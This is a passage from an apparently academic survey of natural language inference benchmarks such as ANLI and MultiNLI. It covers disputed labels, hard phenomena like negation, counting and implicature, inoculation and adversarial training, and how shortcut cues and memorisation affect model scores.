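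All five models that Williams and colleagues fine-tuned did worse on the doubtful pairs. The average probability they gave the label marked correct was 0.39 to 0.49 on pairs thought to be mislabelled and 0.44 to 0.57 on ambiguous pairs, while their overall accuracy was 56 to 63%. A low probability is desirable on the mislabelled pairs, because a good model should disagree with a wrong label.

The doubtful pairs are too few to explain most of the failures. If the average probabilities are treated as accuracies, removing them all would raise ALBERT's overall score from 63% to about 64% and RoBERTa's from 56% to about 57%. Counting every answer on those pairs as correct would raise ALBERT's score only to about 67%.

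The number of doubtful labels is uncertain, however. Of the 300 pairs both experts tagged, the main expert marked 8 as wrongly labeled and the second marked 17. Judging by the published agreement rate, only about three pairs were on both lists. The overlap on ambiguous pairs was just as small. One expert's marks may therefore miss many pairs that another careful reader would question.

### Which of the six phenomena leave room for another label

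Counting leaves the least room for disagreement about the label. Few readers would object that the Demand Institute might have had a third founder, or that Jonathan might not be a man. None of the ten reasons for disagreement that Jiang and de Marneffe identified concerns counting. In their example of the 40,000 people, everyone can agree on the number but still disagree about whether it counts as "many".

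Ordinals are usually clear too, although pairs involving "first" and "last" can be ambiguous. In one ANLI example, the premise is that *Diablo* was the first Western starring Scott Eastwood, and the hypothesis is that it was the last. The gold label is contradiction, but both statements would be true if he never starred in another Western, so neutral is defensible. The expert tagged the pair as ordinal and marked it as ambiguous.

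Negation alone doesn't make a label disputable. In the data that Chew and colleagues analysed, annotators departed from the consensus slightly more often when only one of the two sentences contained a negation, but the effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for ambiguity. Even a pair for which Jiang and de Marneffe found no source of disagreement didn't get a unanimous label. Its premise is "you can't do that in a skirt" and its hypothesis is "You can do anything in a skirt". Of 100 people, 74 chose contradiction and 23 chose neutral. Labels become more debatable when the negation depends on something unstated, as in the pair about the suspected Mafia boss.

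People can disagree about the label for an idiom when the literal reading is also possible or the figurative one is vague, as with the money that "got up and walked away". The studies that collected many labels didn't examine idioms separately, so there is no comparable measure of how often this happens.

In Jiang and de Marneffe's sample, at least 80 of 100 people chose the same label for only 3 of the 24 implicature pairs and none of the 12 presupposition pairs. Given the premise "What changed?", 76 people labelled the hypothesis "Nothing changed" neutral and 20 labelled it a contradiction, although the question presupposes that something changed. But 12.5% of implicature pairs reached that level of agreement, close to the 13.3% for likely inferences, and the researchers drew most of the pairs from a set chosen for disagreement. The figures therefore show that people disagree about the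 labels for implicature and presupposition, but not that they disagree more than they do for other kinds of pairs.

Readers can also disagree about exhaustification. In one item, the premise is that some of the most authentic papyrus is sold at the Pharaonic Village in Cairo, and the hypothesis is that the village is "the only place" to buy authentic papyrus. Readers who take "some" to imply that other places sell it too can answer contradiction, while those who don't can answer neutral. Jiang and de Marneffe report 41 votes for contradiction, 39 for neutral and 2 for entailment, which add up to only 82. ANLI's label for the hypothesis that Singh won many awards can be disputed for the same reason.

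ALBERT also fell furthest below its overall accuracy on the pragmatic and exhaustification pairs. Disputed labels would explain the whole gap if ALBERT gave defensible answers that were marked wrong on about 22 of the 154 pragmatic pairs and 24 of the 198 exhaustification pairs, beyond the usual number for groups of that size. That is possible, since it got roughly half of each group wrong. Collecting 100 labels per pair would test this. Nie, Zhou and Bansal paid workers up to about 50 cents for ten labels, so at that rate the two groups would cost less than $2,000 in worker pay.

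### What to do about disputed labels

One remedy is to accept more than one label for a pair. Jiang and de Marneffe counted a label as valid if at least 20 of 100 people chose it, and trained RoBERTa to predict every valid label. They preferred this to adding a fourth label, "complicated", because it shows which readings are possible and the model recovered more of those readings. A benchmark scored this way would accept both "entailment" and "neutral" for the parachute pair. It would also have to penalise extra labels, since a model could otherwise get full marks by always giving all three.

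Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, and Nie, Zhou and Bansal, instead recommend scoring models against the full spread of human answers. This keeps the difference between a 51–49 split and a 79–21 split, but the same spread can have different causes. Jiang and de Marneffe point out that 63 of 100 votes for entailment may mean that most people consider an uncertain inference likely enough, or that people understood the sentence in two ways and were each certain of their answer. A probability of 0.63 for entailment fits the first case well, but in the second the model should recognise that there are two readings.

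Better instructions can prevent some disagreements. In *Annotation Difficulties in Natural Language Inference*, Kalouli, Real and colleagues gave the same 100 pairs to three groups of three students. One group got SNLI's instructions, one got more detailed instructions, and one got only a brief definition of the labels. On pairs the researchers expected to be clear, agreement was 77 with the detailed instructions, 72 with SNLI's and 51 with the brief definition. On pairs they expected to be controversial, it was 53, 52 and 39. The students with only the brief definition agreed least but found the task easiest. No set of instructions removed the disagreement, and with such small groups, differences between the students could explain some of the gaps between groups.

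For implicature, the instructions could tell annotators whether to include what a writer suggests without stating it, or a dataset could give a label for each reading, as IMPPRES does. Neither approach tells annotators how much background knowledge to use or whether to treat an excerpt as complete, so exhaustification would need its own instruction.

Models also fail on pairs whose correct label is clear. Kalouli and colleagues point out that pairs can be hard for models but easy for people. People can easily see that "The man walked the dog" doesn't entail "The dog walked the man", although the sentences contain the same words. They suggest having annotators rate each pair's difficulty, so that researchers can score models separately on the clear pairs. On the expert-written test of 2021, the best model stayed about seven points below people even with disputed pairs removed. Several failures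 on constructed negation pairs are also clear, such as accepting "more than three" after "not two, but three".

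## Effects of more training data, larger models and reasoning before answering

Even for pairs whose labels nobody would dispute, Williams and colleagues couldn't tell whether models fail on counting, idioms, implicature and exhaustification because these are rare in the training data or because they are hard to learn.

To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers can add examples of the phenomenon to a model's training data and test it again. If rarity caused the failures, the score should rise, but a higher score proves little unless the model also stays accurate on ordinary pairs and handles new forms of the phenomenon. A model could do better on negated pairs by getting worse at everything else. If it has learned to compare numbers, it should also manage numbers that never appeared in its training data.

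### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, turned this into a standard method. They take a model trained on one dataset, continue its training on a small number of examples from a harder test, and then measure it on unseen examples from both. They interpret the result in one of three ways:

- If the model now does well on both, the original training data lacked examples that the model could easily learn from.
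- If neither score changes, the weakness is in the model.
- If the score on the original dataset falls, the two datasets conflict, perhaps because one has artefacts that the other lacks.

Liu and colleagues further trained two networks older than BERT on examples from five of the stress tests built from MultiNLI. The negation test adds the words "and false is not true" to each hypothesis. After 100 examples, the stronger network, ESIM, had closed over 90% of the gap between its scores on the negation test and on MultiNLI, and it did as well on MultiNLI as before. But a model can pass this test just by ignoring the added words, so the result is little evidence that such training helps with negations that affect the answer.

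The result on the numerical test was more suspicious. ESIM closed the whole gap after training on 100 examples, but its MultiNLI score fell substantially. Liu and colleagues doubted that a network could learn arithmetic from so few pairs, and found that three simple rules were enough to score over 80%. About 35% of the hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are neutral. Only a third of the pairs in the published test are neutral, so these two phrases identify nearly all the neutral pairs. ESIM could have improved by learning the phrases without comparing any numbers.

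### New words, new names and new numbers

Geiger and colleagues ran a stricter version of the experiment on negation. Their BERT model, trained on SNLI, scored 94.4% on affirmative sentence pairs in which one sentence uses a more general word than the other, such as "plants" instead of "flowers", but 2.2% on the negated pairs. A model that ignored "not" would score about that low, since "not" reverses every answer.

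Adding MultiNLI to the training data hardly changed the scores, although it has about 18,000 pairs with a negation in both sentences and SNLI has only 38. The researchers then trained BERT on some of their own negated pairs and tested it on negated pairs with different words. It scored 90.0%, and its SNLI accuracy stayed at about 90%. The model had already seen plenty of pairs containing "not", but it had lacked pairs in which the negation reverses the answer.

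This test is easier than it looks, though, because the "not" always applies to the word that changes. A simple baseline that ignores word order scored 95.5% on the same negated pairs after training. The baseline lost 13 points on SNLI and ESIM lost 31, so BERT was the only model tested that passed both checks.

In *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019) generated sentence pairs from templates for eight topics in logic, including negation and counting. In one counting pair, the premise lists everyone Nellie has visited, and the hypothesis is that she has visited more than 10 people. After ordinary NLI training, BERT averaged 47.3% accuracy on the six basic logic topics. After further training on at most 3,000 examples per topic, it averaged 98.0%, and its accuracy on MultiNLI fell by 1.3 points. The test pairs used new names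 for people and places but the same templates. When the researchers trained models from scratch on a single topic, counting was the hardest to learn.

Their pairs also often contain an explicit "only", as in "Dave has only visited Israel", so the model, unlike a reader of ANLI, doesn't have to assume that a list is complete. The high scores are therefore not evidence that training would fix exhaustification.

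BERT did much worse when the numbers varied instead of the names. In *Diversify Your Datasets* (2019), Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues tested pairs such as "My marriage lasted more than 7 years" and "My marriage lasted more than 2 years". BERT trained on MultiNLI scored 39.8% overall and only 1.7% on neutral pairs. With 100,000 training examples, it became almost perfect on new sentences with numbers from the same wide range, but its MultiNLI score fell by up to 6.5 points. Under Liu and colleagues' method, the improvement on the numerical pairs would indicate a gap in the training data.

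When Rozen and colleagues trained BERT only on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on numbers from 60 to 79 or 200 to 299, using the same sentence templates, its score stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples and had stopped rising. Numbers from 30 to 49 form only 400 ordered pairs, or 3,600 combinations if each number can stand alone or follow "more than" or "less than". The training set was large enough to show BERT every combination about five times, and the researchers suspected that BERT had mostly memorised them.

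Whether a failure seems to come from a phenomenon's rarity in the training data or from its difficulty depends on how much the test items differ from the training items. Rarity seems the better explanation for failures on negation that reverses an inference, at least in simple sentences. BERT had difficulty learning to compare numbers in a general way, but it is only one small model from 2018. The adapter that repaired counting in Qwen3-8B suggests that a modest amount of training can help with counting too. Failures on idioms probably came from missing knowledge of the expressions, since teaching their meanings helped far more than adding sentence pairs.

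### Training models to handle negation

Other researchers have tried to teach negation during pretraining, before a model sees any NLI pairs. Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021) did this in *Understanding by Understanding Not* because BERT did poorly on pairs with added negation. Without this training, their BERT model scored 89.5% on ordinary SNLI pairs but 44.2% on the negated ones. On MultiNLI, its score fell from 83.0% to 60.6%.

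To address this, they negated Wikipedia sentences automatically and showed BERT each original next to its negated version, with a word hidden. One example is "Humans have a rational soul. Humans do not have a rational ___." Training then made the original word, "soul", less likely. If *p* is the probability BERT gives to that word, the penalty is:

penalty = −ln(1 − *p*)

This is 2.3 when *p* is 0.9 and 0.1 when *p* is 0.1. In an equal number of examples, the second sentence was an exact copy of the first, and training kept BERT's predictions close to its original ones. Without these examples, BERT might have learned to avoid repeating a word whether or not the sentence was negated.

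The method worked on sentences like "iOS is not developed by ___". Averaged over four sets of facts, BERT's top guess was the answer ruled out by the negation 9% of the time before the extra training and 4% afterwards. The method helped much less on SNLI and MultiNLI, where accuracy on the negated pairs rose from 44.2% to 46.0% and from 60.6% to 60.9%, respectively. With about 1,500 pairs in each set, the margin of error is 2.5 points. On negated pairs from RTE, a much smaller dataset, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 74.5%.

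Hosseini and colleagues think fine-tuning on the large datasets made BERT forget what it had learned about negation. They tried mixing some of the negation training into the MultiNLI training, which should have limited the forgetting, but it didn't help. The large datasets may also directly train the model to wrongly treat "not" as a sign of contradiction, because examples containing the word are so often labelled that way.

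Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, used two other pretraining tasks, which also need no human labels:

- **Next-sentence polarity:** given one sentence, the model predicts whether the following sentence contains a negation.
- **Next-sentence choice:** given two sentences, the model decides whether the second really follows the first or is a version with its negation added or removed. After "The computer screen stayed blank", the true continuation is "It didn't display any images", and the false one is "It displayed some images".

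The table shows accuracy on the same sets of negated pairs, after each model had also trained on the matching NLI dataset.

| Model and extra pretraining | RTE | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, none | 52.7% | 44.8% | 63.5% |
| BERT-base, polarity | 60.7% | 50.9% | 63.8% |
| BERT-base, choice | 74.5% | 47.4% | 65.0% |
| RoBERTa-large, none | 84.7% | 56.0% | 69.9% |
| RoBERTa-large, polarity | 81.1% | 53.6% | 69.7% |
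| RoBERTa-large, choice | 87.2% | 56.5% | 69.9% |

The extra pretraining helped BERT and did little for RoBERTa-large. Replacing BERT-base with RoBERTa-large, without the extra pretraining, added 11 points on SNLI and 6 on MultiNLI, more than either pretraining task added to BERT. The large RTE gains are hard to judge because both teams' improved models reached 74.5%, but Hosseini and colleagues measured 65.5% for an ordinary BERT-base model and Rezaei and Blanco measured 52.7%.

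The gains were clearer on CondaQA, a set of questions about passages that contain negation. Each passage comes with edited versions that reword the negation, change what it applies to or remove it. The strictest score counts a question only if the model answers it correctly for the original passage and all the edits. On this score, RoBERTa-large rose from 29.6% to 34.8%, and the smaller RoBERTa from 2.4% to as much as 17.6%. Rezaei and Blanco warn against relying on sentences like the iOS one, since a model filling the blank at random would almost never give the denied answer.

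### Training on pairs that fool a model

ANLI's rounds were a kind of inoculation, because each new target model was trained on pairs that had fooled an earlier one. The falling share of numerical pairs is weak evidence that this training worked, because the source texts also changed.

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace and colleagues ran a controlled comparison over many more rounds, 20 in total. Three separate groups of workers wrote hypotheses for ten fixed passages. One group wrote without a model, another tried to fool a fixed model, and the third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses, which other workers checked.

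Training on ordinary pairs gave the best scores for the first four rounds. After that, more ordinary pairs didn't help much, while adversarial pairs, written against a changing model, kept raising accuracy. After 20 rounds, a RoBERTa model trained on the adversarial pairs reached 84.4% on the expert-written test. It made 26% fewer errors than a model trained on ordinary pairs, which implies an accuracy of about 79% for that model. The adversarial pairs were more varied and contained fewer artefacts, but each cost about twice as much.

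None of the three training sets changed the model's scores much on the MultiNLI test with unfamiliar genres or on HANS, a test of word-overlap shortcuts. Even with roughly 700 training examples per passage, the RoBERTa model remained 9 points below people on those same passages. The researchers didn't score the phenomena separately, so the study doesn't show whether the training fixed, for example, negation before exhaustification.

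### Scores of larger and newer models on ANLI

The first large language models were not fine-tuned on ANLI and did very badly on it. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), every version of GPT-3 except the largest scored about 33%, which is chance, even with solved examples in the prompt. On round three, the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, closed almost half the gap between chance and the best system of the time.

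Among later open models, larger ones still score higher. Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026), in *The ROI of Small Examples*, tested a small and a large model from each of three families on round three. Without examples in the prompt, the small models had label-averaged F1 scores of 45.5 to 47.0 and the large ones 60.0 to 61.5. Adding 1 to 55 solved examples raised scores by 2 to 7 points, far less than moving to the larger model did. These gains from examples are slightly overstated because the researchers took each model's best result over several kinds of prompt.

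In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measured a wider range of models on all three ANLI rounds. The last two columns of the table show how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained after the researchers deleted every noun from the test pairs.

| Model | ANLI accuracy | MultiNLI accuracy | Kept without nouns, MultiNLI | Kept without nouns, ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 56.1% | 87.8% | 72% | 24% |
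| OLMo 3 7B | 51.4% | 88.8% | 68% | 14% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 55.6% | 67.2% | 47% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.7% | 74.2% | 49% | 25% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 61.6% | 89.3% | 70% | 19% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 63.6% | 80.7% | 36% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 71.4% | 81.5% | 56% | 26% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.2% | 88.9% | 63% | 29% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 77.9% | 71.8% | 43% | 38% |

Clean ANLI accuracy ranges from 51% to 78%, and newer or larger models don't always do better. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answering without reasoning, barely beat the 2019 RoBERTa model, partly because DeepSeek favours one label. Of two OLMo models trained on the same data, the larger scored 10 points higher. Qwen3.8-27B scored 14 points higher than that larger model despite having fewer parameters, so training must account for much of the difference. The later ANLI rounds are still harder. After a correction for its bias towards certain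 labels, OLMo 3 32B scored 74% on round one and 57% on round three, although no worker had written examples to fool it.

### Removing words from the test pairs

People find many pairs hard or impossible to label once the nouns are gone. If a model still gives the right label, it must be using something else. To compare models that start from different scores, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis calculate the share of above-chance accuracy that survives:

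share kept = (accuracy without the words − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance)

Without nouns, Qwen3.8-27B kept 63% on MultiNLI, where it labelled about 68% of the pairs correctly, and 29% on ANLI, where it labelled about 45% correctly. Every model that answered directly also kept more on MultiNLI than on ANLI.

Deleting number words reduced the above-chance accuracy of four open models by only 2 to 4% on MultiNLI, but by 29 to 35% on ANLI. The label seldom depends on numbers in MultiNLI, so a model could fail at every numerical inference and still score well there.

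MultiNLI has been online for years, and the models may have memorised its pairs. The pretraining text for the OLMo models is public, so the researchers searched an earlier version of it for exact 13-word sequences from the pairs. The text contained the premises of about 72% of the round one pairs and 21% of the MultiNLI pairs, but hardly any of the longer hypotheses from either. Models lost as much accuracy on pairs whose premises were in the text as on the others. Of the 80 comparisons, 7 showed a reliable difference, when about 4 would be expected by chance, and the differences went in both directions.

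The other explanation is that the remaining words contain clues to the label. To test this, the researchers split the MultiNLI pairs into those that a simple classifier could label from the hypothesis alone and those it couldn't. For Qwen3.8-27B and the two OLMo models, deleting nouns hurt performance less on the first group than on the second. Deleting everything except nouns and verbs, which removes "not", "no" and "never", hurt performance more on the first group.

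The best evidence comes from 368 new pairs, based almost entirely on Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026, so no model could have memorised them. Two language models wrote most of the hypotheses, some under MultiNLI's instructions and others under instructions that ruled out the known clues. Negation words appeared in 39% of the MultiNLI-style contradictions and in none of those written without clues. When the nouns were deleted, all eight language models kept more of their accuracy on the MultiNLI-style pairs (50 to 75%) than on the pairs without clues (37 to 57%). When the words that carry the clues were deleted, all seven models tested this way kept more of their accuracy on the pairs without clues.

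Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that models do well on damaged MultiNLI pairs because of shortcuts, not memorisation. This is convincing for the open models. GPT-4o, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed little sign of the effect on MultiNLI itself, and their training data are secret, so they could have memorised part of the dataset. The new pairs also have weaknesses. A single volunteer labelled most of them, and the researchers dropped any on which a volunteer disagreed with the intended label, which probably made the set easier. Every model scored 93 to 100% on the undamaged new pairs, so the models could draw simple inferences without clues, even though their MultiNLI scores are poor evidence of this.

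### Answering with and without reasoning

Grok 4.7 is the only model in the table that reasons before answering. It has the highest ANLI score, and without nouns it kept nearly as much of its accuracy on ANLI as on MultiNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis treat this as a possible exception to the pattern, but they ran Grok on only the first 400 items of each task. This gives a margin of error of about 5 points on its MultiNLI score without nouns, and 13 points on the share of accuracy it kept. They also say that every other system kept at least twice as much on MultiNLI as on ANLI, but Mistral Large 3 kept 36% on MultiNLI and 23% on ANLI. Grok can't run without reasoning, so it's unclear from these figures how much of its lead over Qwen3.8-27B comes from reasoning rather than other differences between the models.

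Comparing the same model with and without reasoning avoids this problem. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) does so for sentences with nested clauses, like the one in its title. On the hardest questions about deeply nested sentences, Claude's accuracy rose from 18.0% to 58.8% with reasoning. But on medium-difficulty questions about the simplest sentences, when these described implausible events, accuracy was 82.5% with reasoning and 95.0% without. The test isn't NLI, but a premise with nested clauses would pose the same difficulty.

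Reasoning could easily improve counting and worsen performance on the pragmatic pairs while leaving the overall ANLI score unchanged. Writing out a list before counting it nearly eliminated some models' errors, but reasoning made many models read "some" and "or" more literally, which is often wrong under ANLI's labels. The public tags make it easy to check for these opposing effects, even with only 74 counting pairs. If reasoning corrected ten of those pairs and introduced errors in two, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 4% of the time.

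Measuring how much reasoning helps requires answers given without reasoning, which are hard to get. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that 29 open models still answered at length a third of the time when told to show no working. In 16 of 20 published comparisons, nothing had prevented this. The most accurate of the 36 models they tested gained 2.7 points from reasoning when the baseline was its answers after being told to show no working, and 16.0 points when the baseline was its answers after being forced to respond at once. Using the forced answers as the baseline also changed which model gained more in about one in five pairs of models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis avoided the problem for the open models because their next-word scoring leaves no room for hidden working.
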